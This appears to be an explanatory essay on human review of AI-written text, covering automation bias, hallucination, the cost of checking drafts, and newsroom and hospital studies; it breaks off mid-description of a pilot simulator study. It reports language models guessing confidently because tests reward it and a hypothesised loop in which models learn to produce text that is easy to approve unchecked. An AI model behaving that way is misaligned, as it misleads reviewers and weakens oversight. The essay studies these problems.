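# Human oversight of AI systems that write the whole text

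## What "human in the loop" means, and what changes when a model writes the whole text

A system has a "human in the loop" when its output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. Engineers and soldiers used the phrase long before chatbots existed. Lawmakers, software companies and employers now apply it to almost any use of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people would object to a machine acting alone, so it covers very different kinds of work. In a benefits office, for example, older software gave a clerk a risk score, such as a 70 per cent chance that a claim contained an error. The clerk weighed the score against the file, made a decision and wrote to the claimant. Newer software writes the whole letter, including the decision, the reasons, the sums and the paragraph about appeals, and the clerk presses a button marked "Approve". Both versions of the office have a human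 in the loop. But the older software forced the clerk to think about the claim, because the clerk couldn't just send the claimant a risk score. With the newer software, the clerk can approve the letter without thinking about the claim and still appear to be doing the job.

The human checkpoint is the point at which the clerk must approve, change or reject the letter, and the reviewer is the clerk who examines it there. Some systems have no checkpoint. The usual way of classifying systems by their human oversight comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. For the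 benefits office, "on the loop" would mean that letters go out automatically while somebody watches and can stop them, and "out of the loop" would mean that they go out unwatched.

The boundaries between the categories were unclear from the start. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator might as well have been absent. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, agreed that an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp" would provide no effective oversight. Opponents and supporters both judged the arrangement by what the operator could do in practice, which is also the right test for letters.

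### Three histories of one phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it has several origins. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and argue that these three traditions have now converged on the ordinary user of AI.

In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. The pilot monitors the autopilot and takes over when something goes wrong. To do this, the pilot must stay attentive through long uneventful stretches, keep track of what the aircraft is doing, and be able to fly it by hand. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) describes China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged about 30,000 feet towards the ocean.

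In the weapons line, the person is there to authorise an action. Oversight depends on whether the officer, at the moment of that one decision, knows enough about the target, is free to refuse, and will answer for the result. An officer could make that decision well without being able to fly an aircraft.

In machine learning, people supply the labels, corrections and preferences from which a system learns. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example called Crayons, in which users painted strokes on a photograph to mark foreground and background, then painted again where the program had failed to separate the two. A bad stroke did little damage because the next one could repair it. Even so, people turned out to be awkward sources of data. In one experiment a robot asked its human teachers a constant stream of questions, and some reported that they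 had begun to "turn their brain off". Other experimenters found that people who train a machine by reward give more praise than criticism.

A clerk who approves machine-written letters is expected to catch errors such as a wrong sum, as a pilot would, and also authorises each letter in the office's name. The click on "Approve" may also be sent to the developer as evidence that the letter was good. These jobs conflict, because a developer collecting training data wants many quick answers, while a careful authoriser is slow and sometimes refuses. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the developer treats their approvals as evidence of success, and the next version of the system produces text that is even easier to approve without checking. They infer this loop from studies of flattery and over-trust in chatbots, and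 do not measure it in an office. Whether approvals reach the developer as training data also depends on the contract. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its business terms not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services, so an office on those terms may not contribute to such a loop.

Industry uses the phrase more loosely still. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, collected three meanings from technology executives in 2025: AI assists a person who gives it instructions, AI hands over to a person at key moments such as entering payment details, and a person reviews the final work. Under the definition used here, a person is in the loop only if the output has to pass through them before it takes effect, so typing the request is not enough.

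### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, already described much of what is difficult about the clerk's new job. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

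Both tasks are harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skill to control the plant, and will have to take over when it is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build one up. Monitoring is hard because, as laboratory studies of vigilance had shown, even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

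Bainbridge's more serious irony is that the company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to decide which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training because their operators get so little practice.

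Some of this clearly does not carry over to a benefits letter. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, but a letter can wait, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The clerk may also know things about the claimant that the software lacks, which would make the task possible. A clerk with half an hour for each letter is in a far better position than an operator facing an alarm, though few offices probably buy such software to give clerks that much time. In another respect the clerk is worse off, because a display can show a tank's temperature beside its target value, and a letter has no target to be compared with.

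Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Sellen and Horvitz trace it to accident analyses from the early years of the autopilot, which found that pilots either accepted what the system did or failed to act because it had not alerted them. A reviewer of text can likewise leave a false sentence in, or fail to notice that a needed sentence is missing, since nothing on the page draws attention to a gap. Even a wide-awake reader can have this bias. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, and a reviewer given a finished letter always sees the model's answer first.

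Deskilling means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine. Bainbridge worried most about the second generation of monitors. The monitors of her day were former manual operators who relied on skills they had learned by doing the work, and their successors would never have learned those skills. A clerk who has written benefits letters for ten years probably knows where they go wrong, but one who joined after the software arrived has only ever approved them. Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. Their position paper rests partly on users' own reports and on what they call initial evidence, so it is safer to treat the claim as a serious risk than as an established fact.

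### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow others. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. Each choice is partly random, as *No AI Without PI!* (2025) explains, so the same request can produce two different letters. Many products now also search the web or a client's files, but the basic procedure has no step that checks whether a sentence is true.

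The result can include fabrication, which is invented content presented as fact, such as a source that does not exist. Many writers call this hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem back to 2017 work on neural models whose fluent output did not match the underlying records, a situation very close to the clerk's.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the cause. A model that has seen enough text learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so if the model hasn't learned a given person's birthday, one date looks as plausible as another. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but Kalai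 was born in the autumn. Three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, each gave a different believable but wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it judges whether statements are valid, minus two correction terms. The judging test is an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The correction terms are small in cases like birthdays, where each true date has 364 false alternatives. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with no further training should therefore invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

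Developers then train the model further, partly to correct such habits. On this account, the habits persist because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so always guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The preferences of these humans in the machine-learning loop make the work harder for the human at the checkpoint.

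The models in those examples are now a year and a half old, but the argument does not depend on them, and Kalai and colleagues also apply it to systems that search and reason. In a person's writing, clumsy prose is often a sign of muddled facts, and readers have learned to slow down when they meet it. The argument implies that reviewers can rely less on this sign when a model writes the text, because a model is best at what follows a pattern (grammar, tone, the shape of an official letter) and worst at arbitrary particulars. These include names, dates and reference numbers, which a claimant most needs to be right.

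Even if models never invented anything, their text would still be harder to check than a risk score. An office can eventually compare a risk score with what happened, at least for the claims that somebody investigated, and learn how often the score misleads. Mitchell and colleagues point out that open-ended text often has no single correct answer to check against. Two good letters about the same claim may not share a sentence. A bad letter may contain only true statements and still mislead by its emphasis, or omit the one fact an appeal would depend on. Some errors, such as a wrong sum, are wrong in any wording, but the reviewer has no correct version of the whole letter to compare it with. They must work out what a good letter would have contained to see what this one lacks.

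### Where the checkpoint goes missing

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, use the term "end-to-end solution" for a finished result that AI produces straight from the request, with the person involved only afterwards, if at all. A letter that arrives complete is an example. They contrast this with process-oriented support, in which AI helps with single steps of a task that the person still carries out, for example by gathering the relevant facts from the file while the clerk decides and writes. The clerk then reasons forward from the facts to a decision, whereas a clerk given a finished letter has to reason backward from its conclusion to whatever might have justified it.

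The change is less sharp than the two versions of the benefits office suggest. Older software that recommended a decision outright was already end-to-end in this sense, and Zhang and Reicherts developed their ideas on it. Airline pilots they interviewed said they would not trust an AI's recommendations blindly, but would not want to review every one either. Machine-written text puts anyone who writes for a living in the same awkward position. Whether reviewing such text can save any work is a separate question, and even where it can, the human check may disappear in practice.

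Often the user is the only reviewer. When a person at home asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint, no colleague or editor reads the draft before it is sent. Chatbot makers tell users to check the answers. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that the chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong and may fabricate quotes, studies and citations. Under OpenAI's business terms, the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating the output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Checking is sensible advice, but people tend to ask for help with what they cannot easily do themselves. Someone who wants a summary of a long report has usually not read the report, and someone writing in a second language may be unable to tell that a sentence is rude.

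In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) object to assigning responsibility this way. They studied AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with other software, in a computational biology laboratory, and they quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control". They reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. Such users become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for failures they could not have prevented, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A letter is easier to oversee than an agent in one way, because the clerk can read all of it. But the letter doesn't show how the software arrived at it, and a clerk who sees only the result cannot tell a sound reason from one that merely reads well.

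Elsewhere, there is a reviewer, but they approve text without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues identify one cause as approval fatigue, in which people who must answer many requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they are permitting. Their examples come mainly from programmers who supervise coding agents, but a clerk who spends an afternoon approving benefits letters is in much the same position. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when the agents do well. A clerk who has found nothing wrong in the last two hundred letters has little reason to expect an error in the next. The office's records will not reveal this change, because they show a name, a time and an approval for every letter, whether the clerk spent ten minutes on it or two seconds. The plant logs had a similar problem,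 since operators wrote down numbers without noticing them.

Some systems have no reviewer. A company lets a chatbot answer its customers directly, or a website places a machine-written summary above the articles it summarises. Somebody at the company may look at a sample afterwards, which at best puts a human on the loop. The first person to read any particular message is its recipient, who has no file to compare it with and may not know that a machine wrote it.

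## When checking a text costs less than writing it

Even a conscientious reviewer saves no time if checking a text properly takes as long as writing it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that checking normally does take that long when a model takes over a person's analysis. They write about policing in Britain, where forces are under pressure to use AI to draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming cases. The usual answer to safety worries there is to keep a human in the loop, which they think is "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks.

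An officer who weighs a risk score, like the benefits clerk with the older software, does a different job from the program. A model that writes an assessment of a family does the officer's own job, and the officer must then judge the result. From there the argument takes three steps:

1. To find an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out.
2. If the reviewer can do that, the machine's version was redundant.
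3. If the reviewer can't, checking it properly means redoing the work that the machine was meant to take over.

A police force can therefore have the time saving or the oversight, but more of one means less of the other.

Lawyers have had much the same dispute. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj hypothesised that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater amount of verification work, as summarised in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objected that Yuvaraj had no new evidence, and that firms look for gains on parts of a file, not the whole. The second objection is also relevant to policing. Checking may take as much work as doing for one task and almost none for another, so each step of the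 argument needs testing against particular kinds of text.

### Where the argument fails, and where it holds

People can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a benefits letter awards £90 a week and gives the total for four weeks as £460, the clerk can tell that something is wrong before opening the file. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei collects tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out a similar asymmetry in human memory, where recognising something is a different task from recalling it unprompted. But a reader can only see an error if it conflicts with something else in the text or something the reader already knows. A letter that awards £90 a week throughout and adds it up correctly looks fine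 even if the claimant should get £110.

A reviewer who knows what a text should say still needs the text written. A clerk who has already decided a claim knows what the letter must contain but may still need twenty minutes to write it. Relins and Birks's claim that the machine is redundant whenever the reviewer knows the answer is much stronger for analysis, which they have in mind, because the thinking is the product. The claim is weak for minutes, routine letters and summaries of one's own work, where most of the labour is in the wording.

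A reviewer who lacks the answer does not always have to redo the work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a one-page brief containing figures from three companies' accounts. Writing it by hand takes an analyst 90 minutes. Checking a machine's draft against the accounts and correcting two wrong figures takes 34. These times are invented, but checking is faster because the machine has already gathered the figures and set them out, so the analyst only has to look each one up.

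The argument does hold for a summary of a document that the reviewer hasn't read. Suppose a report takes an hour to read and ten minutes to summarise. A manager can't tell from the machine's summary alone whether it leaves out anything important, and has to read the report to find out. Checking therefore takes at least an hour, and the machine saves at most ten minutes.

The manager might check only a few of the summary's sentences against the report. This can catch false statements but not omissions, and it works less well the longer the text is. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims. In the model, a check that finds no errors is weaker evidence for a long text than for a short one, and weakest where errors are rare. If one claim is false and the reviewer checks five at random, the chance of finding it is one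 in two when the text makes ten claims and one in ten when it makes fifty.

*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a small hospital trial in which 17 clinicians received machine-written summaries of patients' notes. The average time they spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, and most of them called the tool accurate and said it saved time. A saving of 18 seconds is about what one would expect if they still read most of the notes themselves, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they did.

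### When a machine can do the checking

Mathematicians can sometimes accept hundreds of pages of proof without reading them. The author, human or machine, writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows. The reviewer doesn't need to know the proof or derive it, so the dilemma Relins and Birks describe doesn't arise.

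The person still has to confirm that the machine proved the right statement. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and the checker will accept a valid proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This is an omission, like a missing point in a summary, but to find it the reviewer only has to examine the statement and the definitions behind it, and know what they wanted. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of the human effort in AI-assisted work, a person still has to specify what they want even when automatic checking is perfect.

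Ordinary software comes fairly close to this ideal because programmers write tests that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. But code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' scores for the maintainers' strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

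Sometimes they objected to untidy code or a breach of the project's standards. In other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections. Newer models may well do better, but the tests would still cover only what their writers had thought of, and somebody would have to check the rest.

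Software can check less of a benefits letter than it can of code. It can confirm that the weekly amount matches the payment system and that the appeal deadline is correct, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the letter includes the fact that would decide an appeal. These automatic checks are useful because they leave the clerk less to check, but the clerk must still read the letter.

### The cost test

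Whether review saves time depends on four quantities. Let R be the time it takes to check a text, f the share of texts that need a fix, E the time it takes to fix one, and W the time it takes to write the text without the machine. Review saves time only if

R + f × E < W

The office spends R checking every text and E fixing only those that need it, so the left side is the average human time per machine-written text. If checking takes ten minutes, a quarter of the letters need a fix and a fix takes eight minutes, each letter takes twelve minutes on average. The machine saves time only on letters that would take longer than that to write. If instructing the model takes more than a few seconds, that time belongs on the left side too.

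A better model lowers f and perhaps E, but not necessarily R if a person still checks every text, and R alone limits how much anyone can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses a formula with the same structure, and Lijo works through the figures. Experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per attempt, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast as before. If no attempt needs fixing, it goes 3.56 times as fast. GPT-5 is now an old model, but even a flawless model that answered instantly would make the work only 3.7 times as fast if experts still spent 109 minutes on each review. OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks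 roughly 100 times faster, but it counted only the model's time.

The test has a loophole, since the quickest way to reduce R is to stop checking. Lijo imagines a second analyst who receives the same faulty brief, reads it, likes it and passes it on after six minutes. This analyst has saved far more time than the one who took 34, but somebody else will have to deal with two wrong figures. Lijo therefore also counts the time needed to put right the extra errors that get out. If a machine saves 18 minutes a text but three more texts in every hundred go out faulty, the office gains only if a faulty text takes less than 600 minutes to put right (18 divided by 0.03).

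When an office checks a text, it often can't know how much harm a missed error would cause. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

### A newsroom where the check is cheap

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work their human checks take. None had measured it, but Jan Stian Vold, development editor of the regional daily Bergens Tidende, offered estimates. Reporters there write their own stories, and a model writes a short version of each. Writing a short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Checking the model's version takes the reporter from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and an editor then spends another minute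 or two on it. Vold guesses that about one in ten of the model's versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or because it misses what the reporter considers the main point.

The table below applies the cost test to these estimates, in minutes per summary. E equals W because the reporter is assumed to rewrite a faulty summary from scratch, which is about the longest a fix should take.

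| Case | Both checks (R) | Fixes (f × E) | Total | Writing by hand (W) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks, slow writing | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Middle of each range | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Slow checks, slow writing | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Slow checks, quick writing | 4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 3 | −1.3 |

With the middle figures, the machine saves about a minute per summary, or roughly 20 minutes a day across the 15 to 20 stories that the paper's reporters publish. If the reporter and the editor both check slowly, the saving shrinks to half a minute, and if the summary would also have been quick to write by hand, using the machine takes longer. But if the editor would read a handwritten summary anyway, the editor's time is the same either way and can be left out of the comparison. The reporter's check and the occasional fix then take at most two and a half minutes,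 and the machine saves time in every row.

All of this rests on one editor's estimates. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help to fund the research centre that Trattner directs. But Trattner's explanation doesn't depend on exact minutes. The check is quick because the person who wrote the story does it and already knows what the summary should say. That knowledge is why the machine saves time in this newsroom, although the argument from policing implies that it should make the machine redundant.

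An office can also reduce f before anyone reads the text. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests headlines and search terms, and a second model checks them before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system.

### Doctors' replies to patients

Doctors who answer patients' messages know their subject too, but AI drafts seem to have saved them little or no time. According to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a Dartmouth news item about research presented in July 2026, doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The item describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations from a large rural health system's patient portal, the secure website where patients and clinicians exchange messages.

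The paper behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), measured only how much the content of a machine's draft differed from that of a clinician's own reply. It used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models, and ran its tests on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. It didn't time anybody. A language model acting as a judge checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion.

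This gives two scores. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Seegmiller and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low, and treat the result as the share of editing that the draft saves. On the one test set they made public, the best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained what good replies contain. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have deleted four-fifths of the draft and still had to add more than half of the reply. The combined score, averaged over messages, was 0.26.

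By this measure, the best machine draft, which saved 26 per cent, was about as useful as a colleague's. Three experts answered the same 40 messages, and when Seegmiller and colleagues treated one expert's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of what the judge counts as editing is therefore ordinary disagreement between competent clinicians about what to say. A busy doctor might be happy to send a draft that differs from the reply they would have written.

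The paper doesn't establish that editing takes longer than writing. The closest thing to support in Dartmouth's account is the opinion of Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, that changing 75 per cent of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors needed to change less than 30 per cent of the text. He also says that doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team hasn't yet studied how long editing takes.

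The drafts were, however, weak at asking questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while small models without special prompts or training did so in 2 per cent. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of replies, compared with 34 per cent for the clinicians. Dartmouth gives the case of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote in about constant nausea. The draft told her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft could be the wrong reply without containing anything false, so the physician had to think about the patient independently to see the problem.

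Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, did measure time, at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. Their system showed 100 doctors each patient's message together with a draft by GPT-4, and let them start from the draft or from a blank page. Across 919 replies, the doctors started from the draft 58 per cent of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept hardly any of it. The table gives median times in seconds. (The first two columns don't add up to the third, because medians don't.)

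| How the doctor replied | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From a draft, keeping at least a tenth | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From a draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 | 100 | 171 |

A usable draft saved about 14 seconds of writing but added about 19 seconds of reading, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. When the two kinds of draft are weighted by how often they occurred, starting from a draft took roughly 163 seconds, slightly longer than starting from nothing. This comparison is rough because the doctors chose when to use a draft, and those who started from a blank page could also see the draft, so the study has no true measure of W. Replies built on a usable draft were also longer, at 54 words against 34, and patients may or may not have welcomed the extra length.

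Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an American study of more than 10,000 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made the replies longer. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4. A current model would probably write better drafts, which would shorten the editing, but the doctor would still have to read the patient's message, the chart and the draft.

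The newspaper and the hospitals differ mainly in when the thinking happens. W consists of the time needed to work out what to say and the time needed to put it into words. The reporter has worked out what to say before the model starts, so the model does only the wording, and the reporter checks it against a story they know well. The doctor still has to read the message, look at the chart and decide what matters, even when a draft is waiting. The draft can save only the typing time, minus the time it takes to read the draft, and a 34-word reply doesn't take much typing. Relins and Birks are right about working out what to say, which is nearly all of the labour in an intelligence assessment but hardly any of it in a reporter's summary of their own story.

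### What office workers report

Trattner cites two surveys which suggest that office workers are often in a position closer to the doctor's. Workday, a software company, surveyed 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies and found that rework took up nearly 40 per cent of the time AI had saved them, so they still kept most of the saving. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, and found that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. Trattner suggests that the person checking work in an office often didn't do it and must first find out what a right answer would look like.

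Both surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to say, and people are poor judges of how much time these tools save them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that many clinicians felt less burdened by messages when they had AI drafts, although measured savings were inconsistent. Lijo notes that experienced programmers in an early-2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers save time should measure how long some texts take with AI and some without it, including the time spent correcting mistakes.

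## Which roles people could keep

The reporter in Bergen and the doctor answering a patient's message both check machine-written drafts, but only the reporter has done the thinking beforehand. An office that buys such software therefore has to decide how much of the work its staff should still do, as well as whether somebody checks the result. In the benefits office, a clerk could write every letter with some help, read a few letters after they have gone out, or do something in between.

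### Five roles, from the most work to the least

Clerks keep the most work when they remain the author and software helps only with single steps, such as collecting the claimant's payments from the file, finding the rule that applies or commenting on the clerk's draft. The author must know the whole job, and the office saves only the time that those steps used to take. But the author can stop almost any kind of error, including a wrong decision or a missing fact, because clerks find out what the letter needs by working through the claim. The software can still mislead them. If it fails to bring up a medical report, the clerk may decide without it.

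A director sets the task and the evidence, and the model writes. The clerk decides the claim, picks out the documents and tells the model in a few lines what to announce and on what grounds. The Bergen reporter is an unusually thorough director, since the evidence is the reporter's own finished story. A director must know the right result and what supports it but doesn't have to write well, which helps a clerk working in a second language. Directing takes time, because the director has to decide, give instructions and read the draft. It prevents errors that come from a wrong decision or the wrong documents. The model can still invent a reference number, so the director has to read the letter, but can compare it with a decision already made.

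An approver first sees the case as a finished draft. To judge it properly, the approver needs to know everything an author would and have the file open beside the letter, although the job seems to need only careful reading. The time this takes is the checking time in the cost test. An approver can stop errors that show on the page, such as a rude sentence or a total that doesn't add up, and anything that conflicts with what they happen to know about the claimant. Omissions and wrong decisions that look plausible are much harder to stop.

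A handler of exceptions sees only the letters that meet a rule, such as those involving a disputed claim or a large repayment. The software sends the rest itself. The total cost is low, but each case takes a long time and the handler needs more skill than an ordinary clerk. Handlers can stop errors only in the cases that reach them. Suppose 20 letters in 1,000 are faulty, and the software passes on 50 letters that include 12 of the faulty ones. Even if the handler catches all 12, the other eight are still sent.

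The handler's skill is also difficult to maintain. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine diagnoses would leave doctors with only the hardest ones, while complacency and lack of practice made them worse at diagnosis. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to medicine. They don't measure the effect, but a trainee who never sees an ordinary case would plainly have trouble recognising an unusual one.

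An auditor reads a sample of letters after release, and must know what a good letter looks like and enough about sampling to tell a cluster of chance errors from a real fault. The work takes little time because the sample can be small. It comes too late to stop errors in the sampled letters, but the office can send corrections and prevent the same errors in later letters.

### Answering for a text and checking it

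Choosing one of these roles doesn't settle who is accountable for the letter. The accountable person has to explain any mistake, correct it and accept the consequences, whereas a checker's job is to look for mistakes. A newspaper's proofreader may read every word but be accountable for very little, while its editor is accountable even for stories they have never read.

In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) use "responsibility gap" to mean a mismatch between people's responsibility and their actual control. They argue that at least one accountable person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. A clerk who approves two hundred letters in an afternoon is a poor candidate for that role, even if their name is on every letter. The manager who chose the software, sets the number of letters and can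 switch the system off has the control, and could get the understanding from regular audits. An office can therefore stop checking every letter and still have someone accountable for them all, although the law may require more.

Mao and colleagues want engineers to deal with this before they build the system. For each human role, the engineers ask what control or knowledge the person would lack, then write a requirement to supply it. In the benefits office, the requirements might be that the screen shows the file beside the letter and that the clerk can send a letter back without having to justify the delay. In a user study of mostly students, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. The team hasn't yet tried the method on a real industrial project.

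### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

The main argument for bringing people in earlier is that authors and directors can reason forward from the facts, while approvers have to reason backward from a finished decision. Backward reasoning is riskier because most plausible conclusions have something in their favour. Suppose a letter refuses a claim because the claimant has £17,000 in savings, which is over the limit. A clerk approving the letter opens the file only to confirm that figure, finds it in the account and approves the refusal. A clerk who began with the file might have asked where the money came from and found that £3,000 of it was a back payment that doesn't count under the rules.

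Zhang and Reicherts draw on several of their own experiments to argue against giving people complete recommendations. In one, people became more likely with repeated use to rely on an AI's recommendation when they shouldn't have. This happened even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period, so fatigue from long sessions doesn't fully explain it. An office that tests its reviewers in their first week may therefore overestimate how well they will do later.

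Two further studies, with different methods and tasks, compared easy decisions with hard ones. People often relied on the AI sensibly when the decision was easy but over-relied on it much more when it was hard. Zhang and Reicherts explain that a recommendation does little to help someone understand a problem, so a person who was already unsure has little choice but to accept it. Approval is therefore a weaker safeguard on difficult cases, where offices tend to want a human check most.

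Their alternative, process-oriented support, can take many forms, and the right one depends on what people find hard about the task. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that guides pathologists to regions of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing the model's prediction of whether there is one. Its designers set it to include doubtful regions, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the regions it selects can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The same approach might help the manager with an unread report. Software could mark every passage that might matter, including many that turn out not to. Provided it missed very little, the manager could read those passages instead of a finished summary, which would take longer than reading the summary but less time than reading the whole report.

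### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on diversions, in which pilots must choose another airport because of a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and put them in a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports. Each pilot used one of four versions of the tablet's software:

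- The recommendation version ranked the airports when an emergency occurred and suggested up to three.
- The continuous version showed its table during normal flight as well, with possible problems such as a wet runway highlighted in yellow or red, but never suggested an airport.
- The combined version gave the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline version gave the plain table in an emergency, with no AI.

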